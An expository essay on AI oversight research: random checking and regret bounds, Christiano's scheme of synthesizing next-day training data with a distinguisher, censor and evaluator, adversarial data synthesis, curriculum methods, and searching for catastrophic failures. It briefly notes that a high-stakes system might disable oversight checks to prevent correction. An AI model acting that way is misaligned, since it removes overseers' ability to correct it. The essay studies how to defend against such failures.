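Random checks find mistakes slowly. If the overseer checks 1% of decisions, a system with a mistaken idea will make 99 unchecked bad decisions on average before the overseer sees one. A bound of ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions. These are averages, and about one time in twenty the first correction takes 300 bad decisions or more.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It bounds regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best rule in its class. Suppose a learner that sees the correct answer every time has regret of at most R(k) after k decisions. If it instead makes T decisions and sees the correct answers to a random subset of them, k on average, its regret is at most (T/k) × R(k). Checking 1% of decisions makes this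 bound 100 × R(k).

At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, the system makes about 100,000 bad decisions for each correction. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, and one in a thousand is of a kind it gets wrong. If overseers check 1% of decisions, the first correction comes after about two and a half hours, but they must judge 10,000 decisions a day. If each takes an hour, this is full-time work for 1,250 people. At 0.001%, they judge only ten a day, and the first correction takes about 100 days.

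A capable learner may need fewer corrections because it can use other information. In Christiano's example, an AI that has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the person would object to dropping them, even if no training example involves dropped boxes. But a weak system may have to consult its overseer regularly.

### What the checks depend on

The guarantee holds only while oversight continues. Christiano said that if developers train a system for a month and then release a fixed version, they can guarantee nothing about its behaviour without strong assumptions about the training data. The system may keep making the same mistake. This matters for any product whose developers stop collecting feedback at release.

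The overseer also has to remain competent. Someone who judges one decision a century may forget what the job is, but Christiano thought this was easy to avoid, because one person can review a few decisions a day from a warehouse full of machines. Making sure the overseer understands the decisions is harder. With a very good predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or something the overseer would also have got wrong. If the overseer regularly approves a harmful kind of action, the system will take that action in unchecked cases too, and more checks by the same person won't correct the mistake.

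The remaining condition is that people can undo the errors, or at least tolerate them. Christiano later made this assumption explicit in *Low stakes alignment*, which divided the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes. When stakes are low, no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can respond to distribution shift by collecting new data and retraining. When stakes are high, one decision may do permanent damage before the overseer sees it, or might even disable the checks and prevent any correction. Random checks give little protection here, because a system that needs only one unchecked decision has a 99% chance of getting it. Christiano acknowledged that every form of oversight requires the system to cooperate.

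Most of learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their learner may ask a mentor before it acts, but the share of decisions it asks about must shrink over time. They proved that in the worst case such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

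Their proof divides situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the learner makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. If a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding one. The theorem does not apply directly to checks at a fixed rate of 1%, but those checks usually come after the action, which is too late if the damage is permanent.

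### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also found conditions under which a learner can avoid catastrophe. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and an action the mentor recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The learner then follows its own policy in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero. The 2025 paper extended this result to learners that must also do their ordinary work well.

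These guarantees may take a very long time to become useful. In the 2025 version, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features and a million decisions, and ignoring constant factors, the learner may need to ask roughly 530,000 questions. This is a worst-case limit, and a real system might need far fewer. But the learner also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the speech recogniser that Amodei and colleagues described was often confident when it was wrong about noisy speech.

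Christiano's own next step was to have another AI choose which decisions the overseer should check. In *Handling errors with arguments*, an AI called Alice proposes what a robot should do, and another called Bob can challenge the proposal before the robot acts. If Bob doesn't challenge it, Alice gets 1 point and Bob gets 0. If he does, the two AIs argue and Hugh, the human overseer, gives the winner 1 point and the loser −1. Bob therefore gains by challenging proposals that Hugh is likely to reject, and Hugh spends his time on suspicious decisions instead of random ones. In the primes example, a critic that knows 1 is not prime could direct Hugh to the mistake.

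Bob can also fail at a bad moment, so Christiano proposed giving Bob several chances to challenge each action. Suppose Bob is a mixture of models and only 5% of them are sensible. With 20 chances, there is a 64% probability that at least one sensible model can object, and 90 chances raise this to 99%. If each chance takes as long as Alice's original decision, 20 chances make the system about 20 times slower, which Christiano thought was probably unacceptable. In general reinforcement learning, the number of chances needed might grow until Hugh had to judge every decision. Christiano hoped that special features of the problem would prevent this, but did not work out the details. To save time, he suggested that Bob could check every action only for irreversible harm and examine its quality less often.

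Bob also learns from experience, and may never have seen the kind of situation in which a bad proposal does permanent damage. Some of these situations are too rare or too new to have appeared among the checked decisions. Neither the actor nor its critic can safely learn about them by waiting for them to happen, because the first mistake cannot be undone. The remaining role for generated data is to cover these situations.

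## Generating tomorrow's training data

In the post *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano proposed training a system each morning on invented versions of the situations it would face later that day. Counterfactual oversight needs an overseer for as long as the system runs, and he wanted a method that would still work if the overseer could no longer do the job.

The post is undated, but Christiano probably wrote it in late November 2015. Its examples use 29 and 30 November, and his index lists it directly after "Abstract approval-direction", which Taylor and colleagues' (2016) survey of open alignment problems dates to 28 November 2015. This evidence is only circumstantial, because the index is not in strict date order.

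### Training in the morning, acting during the day

Christiano pointed out that when developers finish training a system before releasing it, they implicitly define correct behaviour as whatever the overseer would have approved of if the same situation had appeared in training. He found this definition unsatisfying because some situations could hardly have appeared in training. For example, this week's training data will not contain a newspaper dated next Thursday, so it is unclear what the definition requires of a system that reads one.

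In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano described the ordinary remedy of making the training data as similar as possible to the data the system will be used on. His synthesis scheme tries to do this before that data exists.

Christiano assumes that there is a steady supply of tasks whose mix changes over time, and that developers keep paying for training. The second assumption is more plausible if many systems share the same training data. For simplicity, he divides time into days, with all training in the morning and all the decisions that matter later in the day. He calls the observations behind those decisions "test data", although nobody is running a test. If people need AI assistants for the morning's work, they use the model released the day before.

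The actor receives an observation and predicts which action a person would recommend. The observation includes the actor's current state, such as its memory, and the action includes its next state.

On the morning of day N, people judge observations from earlier days. Developers tag these observations "day N" and train the actor on them and the judgments. During the day, they tag each real observation "day N" before the actor sees it. The actor therefore predicts what the overseer would have said about the observation if it had come up in that morning's training. People don't have to make any more judgments until the next day.

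The weakness is that some observations from day N obviously come from day N, while every observation with that tag in the morning's training data came from an earlier day. The training therefore doesn't determine how the actor will respond to an observation that is visibly newer.

### Rejecting unfamiliar observations

Christiano's first safeguard is a second model, the distinguisher. It receives a tagged observation and outputs the probability that the observation is test data rather than training data. Developers train it on both kinds of data from all previous days, with their original tags, and weight the two kinds equally.

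An observation from 28 November is test data on that day and could become training data on the 29th. A distinguisher given the same observation for both uses might just memorise it, so developers randomly assign each observation to one or the other.

During the day, every observation goes to the distinguisher first. If the distinguisher gives a probability above 99% that the observation is test data, the system stops and warns the user. Otherwise, the observation goes on to the actor.

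The rule gives a guarantee if the distinguisher is perfect. Let p(x) be the share of observation x in the training data and q(x) its share in the test data. The right probability of "test" is then

q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is at most 99% exactly when q(x) is at most 99 times p(x). The actor therefore handles only observations that were at least 1/99 as common in training as they are in use. If it errs on one in 100,000 training cases, it errs on accepted observations in at most about one in 1,000 of the day's decisions.

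A real distinguisher will be imperfect, and Christiano wanted it to be at least as good as the actor at telling the two kinds of data apart. Otherwise the actor might detect that an input could not have come from training, and behave strangely, when the distinguisher had failed to detect it. The distinguisher has only seen data from completed days, so he also left the latest morning's data out of the actor's training to keep the actor from learning from data the distinguisher had not seen.

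Another option is to combine the two models. The actor could output a symbol, ⊥, instead of an action, with rewards set so that this is worthwhile only when it is 99% sure that its observation is test data. Christiano gave no figures, but a side bet that adds 1 to the actor's reward if the observation is test data and subtracts 99 if it is training data would work, because the expected gain at a probability of 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

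### Why a date is enough to cause a rejection

The distinguisher may reject far too much data. If every observation includes a calendar, the distinguisher can learn from past days that the calendar date matches the tag in test data but is earlier than the tag in training data. It will then reject everything the system sees on 30 November, even if the day's work is identical to the previous day's.

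Letting such observations through does not solve the problem. Christiano imagined an actor whose tag specifies the judgment a person would give on 29 November, while the position of the sun shows that it is already the 30th. The actor might predict how a person would judge the observation on 1 December, or how someone on the 29th would react to data from the future. It might also treat the observation as an old one despite the sun's position, or conclude that it is confused about the weather. Christiano was not sure which it should do.

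The date stands in for more important changes. On 30 November people are working with slightly more advanced AI systems than on the 29th, and the operators themselves may have changed. Christiano expected these differences to be most noticeable in the mornings, when one AI system helps a person train another, and to grow as AI systems play a larger role in the world. He thought it reasonable to require a learning algorithm to apply what it has learned to a new date, but preferred not to depend on its ability to do so.

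The "Knows What It Knows" learner that Taylor and colleagues describe uses ⊥ differently. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. When they disagree, it outputs ⊥ and a person supplies the answer. A new observation, such as a new date, would not trigger ⊥ if all the hypotheses recommended the same action. But efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the useful guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. The distinguisher needs no list of hypotheses, but it cannot tell which differences affect the right action.

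### The synthesizer

If new dates cause rejections because they never appear in training, developers can include them in the training data. Christiano added a synthesizer, which produces artificial observations for day N on the morning of day N. Its reward for each observation is the probability the distinguisher assigns to that observation being test data. People then judge the artificial observations, and developers add them to the training data for the actor and the distinguisher.

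This arrangement also pushes the synthesizer towards realism. Synthetic observations count as training data, so a distinguisher that learns to recognise them will classify them as training data, and the synthesizer will receive little reward. The synthesizer does best when its observations look like real ones from the coming day.

The synthesizer can start from observations that developers have set aside from previous days, and change whatever would look out of date. For an email from 29 November, this might mean a new date and weekday, and perhaps a reply to a meeting that has since taken place.

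The post does not specify when to train the distinguisher on each day's data. On the morning of the 30th, all data with that day's tag are training data, because the real observations have not arrived. A distinguisher trained on them immediately might learn to answer "training" whenever it saw the new tag, and would then let everything through. Developers could avoid this by waiting until the evening, when they have real observations with the same tag for comparison.

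Christiano thought the procedure would be extremely effective if the synthesizer could produce data that the distinguisher could not tell apart from real data, but that this might be quite difficult. He called the synthesizer his last principled proposal. The remaining components are ad hoc ways to make the synthesizer's task easier.

### Hiding what the synthesizer cannot produce

Suppose the pope publishes a message every morning that includes the date and a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature, but only the pope can produce it. The synthesizer may roughly guess the content of tomorrow's message, but it can't forge the signature, so the distinguisher will recognise every attempt as fake.

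Christiano's answer was to hide the signature in the real message too. Another model, the censor, replaces some bits of each real observation with stars before the distinguisher sees it. The censor tries to hide as few bits as possible while ensuring that the distinguisher gives the result at least a 1% probability of being training data. The synthesizer may also use stars, and the actor and distinguisher now work on the censored observations.

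A small example with invented numbers shows how the payoffs fit together. A news agency uses the scheme to file public statements, and the pope's message is 8,000 bits long, including a signature of 512 bits. On the morning of 30 November, the synthesizer starts from the message of the 29th and has three options:

- If it changes nothing, the distinguisher sees the old date and gives a 1% probability of "test". The payoff is 0.01.
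- If it changes the date but keeps the old signature, the signature no longer fits the text. No real message has this fault, so the payoff is close to 0.
- If it changes the date and replaces the signature with stars, the result looks like a real message after censoring. On past days, such messages made up 4% of the test data and 1% of the training data, so the distinguisher answers 4/(4 + 1), and the payoff is 0.8.

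The synthesizer therefore learns to produce the last kind. If it produces enough to make up 4% of the training data as well, the payoff falls to 0.5, and at 16% it falls to 0.2. The payoff is highest for the kinds of test data that the training data still lack.

Christiano did not specify the distinguisher's payoff. A common choice is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If it gives every message an 80% chance of being real, it scores −0.22 on each real message and −1.61 on each synthetic one. Real messages are four times as common, so its average score is −0.50. An overconfident answer of 99% would average −0.93.

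When the real message arrives later that day, the censor has several options.

| What the censor hides | Bits hidden | Probability of "training" | At least 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | No |
| The date | 80 | 0% | No |
| The signature | 512 | 20% | Yes |
| The whole message | 8,000 | 50% | Yes |

Hiding the date does not help, because a distinguisher that can check signatures could try every recent date and find that only 30 November fits. So the censor hides the signature. The distinguisher's 80% is below the limit for rejection, so the actor files the message. The censor could perhaps hide only part of the signature, but ten bits would be too few because the distinguisher could try all 1,024 combinations.

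The censor has now removed the actor's best evidence that the pope wrote the message. This may not matter if the actor's job is to sort statements by topic, but it does matter if the job is to catch forgeries, which requires that evidence.

### Choosing what to leave in

Christiano's more general version of the censor could avoid this loss. The censor chooses a program, runs it on the observation, and passes on both the program and its output, instead of hiding individual bits. For the papal message, the program could check the signature and replace it with the word "valid", which the synthesizer can write without being able to sign anything. Other programs might extract the main features of an observation, or summarise the parts they remove.

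The number of hidden bits is no longer a good measure of how much useful information the censor removes, since a short summary may keep everything important. Only people can judge how useful a censored observation is. They can judge the censored observations that the synthesizer produces, which should look like censored versions of real ones. Christiano could not have them compare a real censored observation with its original, since the scheme exists because people cannot judge the day's real data until the next morning.

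He therefore added an evaluator, which learns from these morning judgments. It receives a censored observation and predicts how a person would score it from 0 to 1. A low score means important information seems to be missing. The censor then aims for a high predicted score, but still has to meet the 1% condition.

Christiano doubted that people could give such scores consistently, since nobody knows what kind of observation deserves 0.73. People also might not know whether the missing part was important. He preferred to show them two censored versions of the same observation and ask which was more useful. The evaluator predicts their choice, and the censor tries to produce versions they would choose. The synthesizer then has to invent pairs of versions, and the distinguisher has to tell invented pairs from real ones. Christiano called this part of the proposal "completely outlandish given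 existing learning techniques".

### Comparison with generative adversarial networks

The synthesizer and distinguisher resemble a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has a generator, which produces samples such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real pictures. The generator's training rewards samples that the discriminator judges to be real. If both become good enough, the samples have the same distribution as the real pictures, and the discriminator can only give each picture a 50% chance of being real.

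Christiano had this method in mind. In *Reward engineering*, another post on Arbital, he described it as one of several that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with an easier one defined by a second learning system. For example, a discriminator can learn to estimate how realistic a picture is, even though nobody can write down a formula for it.

Christiano's scheme involves forecasting as well as generation, because the synthesizer has to imitate data from later the same day, which doesn't exist yet. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the distinguisher has no real examples of the data being imitated. It can only apply what it learned on earlier days about how test data differed from training data.

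The scheme also runs the distinguisher all day to determine what the actor may handle, whereas GAN developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator after training. Its censor changes the real data to make them easier to imitate, a step with no counterpart in an ordinary GAN.

The generator in a GAN may learn to produce a few kinds of sample very well and ignore the rest. A synthesizer with this well-known fault would leave gaps in the actor's training, but a good distinguisher would reject real observations that fell into the gaps, and the operators would notice the rejections.

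A weak distinguisher is more dangerous. Taylor and colleagues considered using a GAN to imitate a person's answers to questions, and warned that a discriminator that can assess grammar but not content will only train the generator to write grammatical answers. A similarly limited distinguisher would reward synthetic observations that look right on the surface and fail to flag real ones that differ from them in substance. The actor would then face situations it had never trained on, and no one would be warned.

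### Where the scheme can fail

The distinguisher is also a trained model, so it is vulnerable to distribution shift too. It was trained on how 29 November differed from the days before, so it should still work if the 30th differs in a similar way. But suppose that on the 30th most of the company's suppliers begin using AI agents to negotiate, and nothing like this has happened before. The synthesizer will probably not have produced data like this. The distinguisher may detect that the negotiations are new, but its training does not guarantee that it will.

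The scheme also assumes that stopping is safe. An office program can leave an invoice for someone to read the next morning, but a car on a motorway can't wait. Rejections need a person to deal with them, and the scheme was meant to work without one. So rejections have to be rare, which again depends on the synthesizer and the censor.

Christiano's main uncertainty was whether the synthesizer could anticipate the next day's data, or whether the censor would have to hide so much that the actor could no longer do its job. He was hopeful because old data could be reused and there were many possible programs for censoring.

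The task is harder because each observation includes the actor's state. A system that works in the world gradually builds a representation of its surroundings, so the synthesizer has to invent a plausible memory along with each plausible input. Developers would also have to train on separate snapshots instead of long interactions, and give up some techniques that were essential at the time. Christiano suggested using this difficulty to test methods for learning representations. A method that works with synthesis may be suitable for act-based agents.

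Christiano judged the scheme "not very good", but good enough to suggest that there is no impossibility result. He considered the remaining difficulty practical and was optimistic that someone could find a better scheme. His conclusion is fair if it concerns the definition of correct behaviour. A successful synthesizer and censor would turn each new situation into one that people could have judged that morning, even if nobody could have predicted its details. But he assumes that the synthesizer and distinguisher are good enough, and gives little reason to think that ordinary training would make them so.

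### What current models can supply

Some of the components are much easier to build now than they were in 2015. A distinguisher for text does not even need a recent model. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), a classifier based on GPT-2 (2019) could partly distinguish two sets of blog text that the model under study had not been trained on. The sets differed because each blog had its own topics and vocabulary. Even this small shift often caused errors in a method for detecting whether a company had trained a model on particular texts. A distinguisher built this way would have the same trouble with a change of topic as with a change of date.

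Researchers have also built generators for data they do not yet have. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) tests models under distribution shift by changing how often certain values occur, such as patients' ages in medical records, and using a generator to fill in the other features. Developers can also use basic facts they already know about the new population. Because the generator learned from existing data, its output reflects the old relationship between age and the other features. The method would suit a hospital whose patients are getting older, but not one that has just introduced a new treatment.

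AI systems can now help choose the training data as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose data and training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. But public benchmarks already measured these failures, whereas Christiano's synthesizer would have to anticipate changes that nobody has measured.

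The evaluator now seems the most familiar of his components, because reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses a model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. No one has built the censor in the form he described, which would learn to hide as little useful information as possible while ensuring that the synthesizer could still imitate real data. The daily cycle that would connect all five models is also unbuilt. Developers who keep dated records could test the hardest part of the cycle fairly easily by having a model generate observations for a day it has no data about, then measuring how well a classifier can tell them from the real ones.

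## Which hard cases are worth training on

The synthesizer described so far is rewarded only for imitating the next day's data. If a dangerous situation makes up one in a million real observations, even a perfect imitator will produce it only about once in a million attempts. At the end of *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano proposed changing the reward so that the synthesizer would look for such situations. The result, adversarial data synthesis, generates plausible training inputs on which the current system behaves badly.

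### A second way to earn the payoff

The new rule still rewards the synthesizer for imitation, but also for producing an observation that the distinguisher classifies as merely possible test data, if the current actor seems to handle that observation badly.

This works only if someone can foresee which cases the actor will handle badly. Christiano's examples of such cases were an object on an important but unexplored boundary between two categories, a situation that depends on preferences the user has never expressed, and something that is simply strange. Here the actor may be uncertain and predict a low payoff for itself, or a second model may predict that the actor will do badly. Christiano thought the synthesizer's task would be very hard, although the synthesizer would not have to be much smarter than the actor and people could help it. If it succeeded, developers could expect reasonable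 behaviour on all the data they can imagine, not only on the data they have seen.

Christiano compared the idea to boosting and hard negative mining, two older ways of emphasising difficult examples. Boosting trains a series of models and gives more weight to the examples earlier models got wrong. In AdaBoost, a well-known version, if the first model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 examples, those 100 carry half the total weight when the second model trains. In hard negative mining, developers might run a pedestrian detector on thousands of photographs without pedestrians and add its false alarms to the training data. Both methods can only emphasise examples somebody has already collected, whereas adversarial synthesis creates new ones.

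Two other methods create new inputs but keep them close to real ones. Data augmentation makes altered copies, such as mirrored photographs or speech with added noise, and developers usually choose the alterations without checking what the model currently gets wrong. The best-known kind of adversarial example targets the model's errors by changing a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gives a different answer. The original label is still correct, so nobody has to label the new photograph. Adversarial synthesis may produce an input that describes events unlike any in the records, so the input has to be plausible rather than close to a real example. An overseer also has to decide what the right action would be.

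### Failures that teach nothing

A synthesizer rewarded for any failure could score well without helping the actor. It could make the actor guess a number that a stranger is thinking of, generate situations that will never occur, or find endless ways to make the actor misplace a comma. Christiano acknowledged that it is hard to define what counts as tripping up the actor. He wanted cases that are hard but that the actor could learn to handle. They should also be fairly realistic, or at least score highly on the importance of the mistake multiplied by the probability of the situation.

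The expected harm from a situation is its probability multiplied by the harm a mistake in it would cause. A €10 million mistake in a situation with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring has an expected cost of €10, the same as a €100 mistake in a situation with a one-in-ten chance. An improbable situation can therefore be worth training on if a mistake in it would be serious enough.

The distinguisher cannot supply this probability on its own, because it only compares how common a case is in use with how common it is in training. It does limit how much the synthesizer can exaggerate a case's frequency. Christiano did not specify the minimum probability for an observation to count as possible test data. If the threshold is 1%, a perfect distinguisher will accept cases that are up to 99 times as common in training as in use. A fraud that appears in one of every million real invoices could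 then make up about one in 10,000 training invoices.

Christiano suggested several tests for whether the actor could learn to handle a case. The simplest is to ask the user whether they think the actor should be able to do better. A user can rule out the stranger's number at once, but may misjudge what a model can learn, and each answer takes the user's time.

Another test is to train the actor on similar examples and see whether it improves rapidly. This measures the property directly, but it requires a training run and similar examples that somebody has already judged.

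Developers could also look at gradients, which show how a small training step on an example would change the model's parameters. They could look for explicit signs of uncertainty, although this would miss a confident mistake like the speech recogniser's. Or they could see how similar models behave, since a case that one of them handles well is clearly not impossible. Christiano added that a user asked for a judgment may use any of these techniques too.

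As with the evaluator, Christiano preferred comparisons to scores. People only have to say which of two mistakes is graver or more fixable. These criteria can conflict, because the only fixable mistake of the two may be one that doesn't matter.

### Four invoices

Suppose an AI system pays a company's invoices, and the synthesizer proposes four cases for tomorrow's training:

- **Perfect forgery:** a thief who has stolen a supplier's signing key sends an invoice that looks exactly like a genuine one.
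- **New account numbers:** every bank in the country replaces all its account numbers overnight.
- **Missing hyphen:** a payment reference contains a hyphen, and the system leaves it out.
- **Lookalike address:** an invoice with new bank details comes from an email address that differs from the supplier's by one letter.

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Failure rate now | Failure rate after training | Times per day | Cost of one failure | Loss prevented per day |
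|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forgery | 100% | 100% | 0.001 | €200,000 | €0 |
| New account numbers | 90% | 5% | 0.000000001 | €10 million | under €0.01 |
| Missing hyphen | 50% | 10% | 10 | €0.10 | €0.40 |
| Lookalike address | 60% | 10% | 0.01 | €20,000 | €100 |

If the synthesizer is rewarded for the system's current failure rate, it will select the perfect forgery, which no training can teach the system to detect. If it is rewarded for the improvement after training, it will select the new account numbers, because the failure rate there falls by 85 percentage points. A rule that favours cases the system gets right about half the time selects the missing hyphen.

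Ranking cases by importance times probability still puts the perfect forgery first, even though training cannot fix it. At current failure rates, the forgery costs the company an average of €200 a day and the lookalike address costs €120. The lookalike address comes first only if cases are ranked by the loss that training would prevent. To calculate that loss, developers need to know how often each case occurs, how much a mistake costs and how much the system can learn.

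### Regret and unsolvable mazes

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to generate training environments automatically. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to find its way through mazes built by another program, the adversary. Randomly placed walls seldom form anything like a maze. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails can simply wall off the goal.

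Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, called the antagonist, which works on the adversary's side. The agent that developers actually want to train is the protagonist. In a maze with layout θ, the adversary's reward is

Regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ),

where U is the score an agent achieves. If the goal is behind a wall, both agents score 0 and the adversary earns nothing. It also earns nothing if both solve the maze equally well. It earns a reward only if the antagonist does better, which proves that a better result was possible. This is an automatic version of Christiano's suggestion to look at the behaviour of similar models.

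Agents that reach the goal faster get a higher score, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes. Dennis and colleagues considered the state in which the protagonist cannot gain by changing its strategy, and the adversary and antagonist cannot gain by changing theirs, separately or together. They proved that in this state, no other strategy would make the protagonist's largest possible regret smaller. They did not prove that training always reaches this state.

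The agents then attempted mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the purely hostile adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

Regret distinguishes a useful case from an impossible one only if the antagonist can solve the useful one. If both agents fail a solvable maze, its regret is zero, the same as for a maze with no solution. The two agents learn in the same way, so they may well share weaknesses.

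Many later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that in a robot navigation task, the two most common estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on layouts it had already mastered. Using actual regret worked well in settings simple enough for it to be computed.

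Even when regret is measured exactly, it can select the wrong cases. Suppose a corridor in a maze splits and nothing shows which branch leads to the goal. An agent that knew the right branch would do better, so regret stays high, but no training can reduce it. An adversary may keep building such corridors and neglect mazes from which the agent could still learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. It proposes keeping the agent's behaviour fixed on the layouts where regret can't be reduced further, then repeating the game on the others.

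### Rewards for learnable difficulty

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, called learnability. If the agent solves a case in a fraction p of its attempts, the score is p(1 − p). The factor p measures how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it could still improve. The score is 0 for cases the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Their method tries the agent on thousands of random layouts and trains it partly on those with the highest scores. It outperformed the regret-based methods they compared it with.

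Language models can apply a similar rule to tasks they write themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a single model both to propose programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver works out one from the other two. A computer runs the program to check the answer. The solver tries each puzzle several times, and the proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds and 1 − p otherwise, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

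The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the solver can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts, a puzzle it solves once gets a reward of 0.875 and a puzzle it solves four times gets 0.5. The method used no human-written puzzles. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of coding and mathematics.

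Developers cannot tell from a model's success rate whether a task is impossible or the model has not yet learned to do it. In *SWE-growth* (2026), Liang, Huang and colleagues had one model generate bugs in real software and gave another model four attempts to repair each bug. Of 63 bugs, it failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, so only 13 would have earned the proposer a reward under Zhao and colleagues' rule. A stronger model then repaired 17 of the 47. After brief training on the stronger model's repairs, the weaker model was tested on five bugs it had always failed to fix, and it could now fix three of them some of the time. If no available model can handle a hard case, developers would have to ask a person whether it is possible.

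A proposer may also learn to produce tasks that are difficult in a useless way. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote theorems for another to prove, as practice for a fixed set of harder ones. When the reward depended only on the solver's success rate, over 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% in the target set. The solver had more theorems it could prove for practice, but they did not help it prove more of the targets.

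Bailey and colleagues corrected this with a third model, which scored each theorem on its relevance to an unsolved target and how clearly it was stated. They estimated that in a very long run the solver would prove 67.1% of the targets with this judge and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, but the generated theorems stayed similar in form to the targets. The judge resembles Christiano's test of asking the user. It also depended on people, who had read the theorems generated in a trial run and added the faults they found to its instructions.

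Researchers have also tried Christiano's other tests. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured improvement directly by training copies of a model on sets of generated mathematics questions. They rewarded the question-writer for how much better the copies then did on problems the original model had failed 128 times. When they rewarded moderate difficulty instead, the questions became much less varied, and one of three question-writers produced questions that taught the model almost nothing. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list this kind of curriculum collapse among the main risks of self-generated training.

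Only about a third of the useful questions came with a fully correct answer. Training on math seems to work despite such errors, but an actor that learns from a wrong judgment about when to send money may repeat it.

This test takes a lot of compute because it requires many extra training runs. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses gradients instead. It rewards a task if a training step on that task would change the model in nearly the same direction as a step on a set of reference problems. This can distinguish between equally difficult tasks that teach different skills. Compared with the reward from *Absolute Zero*, it raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. In a version for theorem proving, the proposer could see the reference problem, and up to 96% of its proposals were near-copies of it. A penalty for similarity reduced this to under 0.5%.

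Developers can use these methods to answer much of Christiano's question about which failures are fixable. The methods help little in judging which failures matter, because they weight every unproved theorem and every unsolved puzzle equally. Measuring improvement and computing gradients also require reference problems that represent the desired ability, and developers may have none for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

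### When the wrong goal is nearly always right

One application of regret comes closer to Christiano's concerns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner of the maze, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. This mistake hardly affects its training score. If the cheese is elsewhere in one in 10,000 mazes and the best possible score is 1, always going to the corner lowers the average by at most 0.0001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may never correct the mistake.

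An adversary that maximises regret would build those rare mazes, because the mouse scores 0 in them when it could have scored 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose largest regret is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible on the true goal in deployment, provided the adversary could have built the mazes that occur there. In their experiments, regret-based training produced the wrong goal less often than training on random mazes, but did not always prevent it.

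The proof requires both the ability to train on the rare cases and a reliable reward in them. Both are easy to provide in a maze, where the program that places the cheese can also check whether the mouse has reached it. In Christiano's example of a situation that depends on preferences the user has never expressed, no program can determine the right answer, so the reward can only be as reliable as the overseer's judgment.

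## Searching for catastrophic failures before deployment

In *Learning with catastrophes*, posted on 28 May 2016, Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once. Ranking cases by expected loss, by contrast, treats a disaster as a large loss that a low enough probability can offset. His example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A companion post, *Red teams*, discusses how to search for situations in which a system would cause a catastrophe.

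### A judge who is available only in advance

Christiano's model divides the agent's experience into episodes, such as single car journeys. Each episode produces a reward r between 0 and 1 and a transcript τ, which records everything the agent observed and did. A judge can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic. The judge might be a quality-assurance analyst for a weak system, but a powerful system would need a team of people and AI systems.

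The judge can assess invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. There is no time to consult the judge during a real episode. If any real transcript is catastrophic, the algorithm has failed, regardless of later reward.

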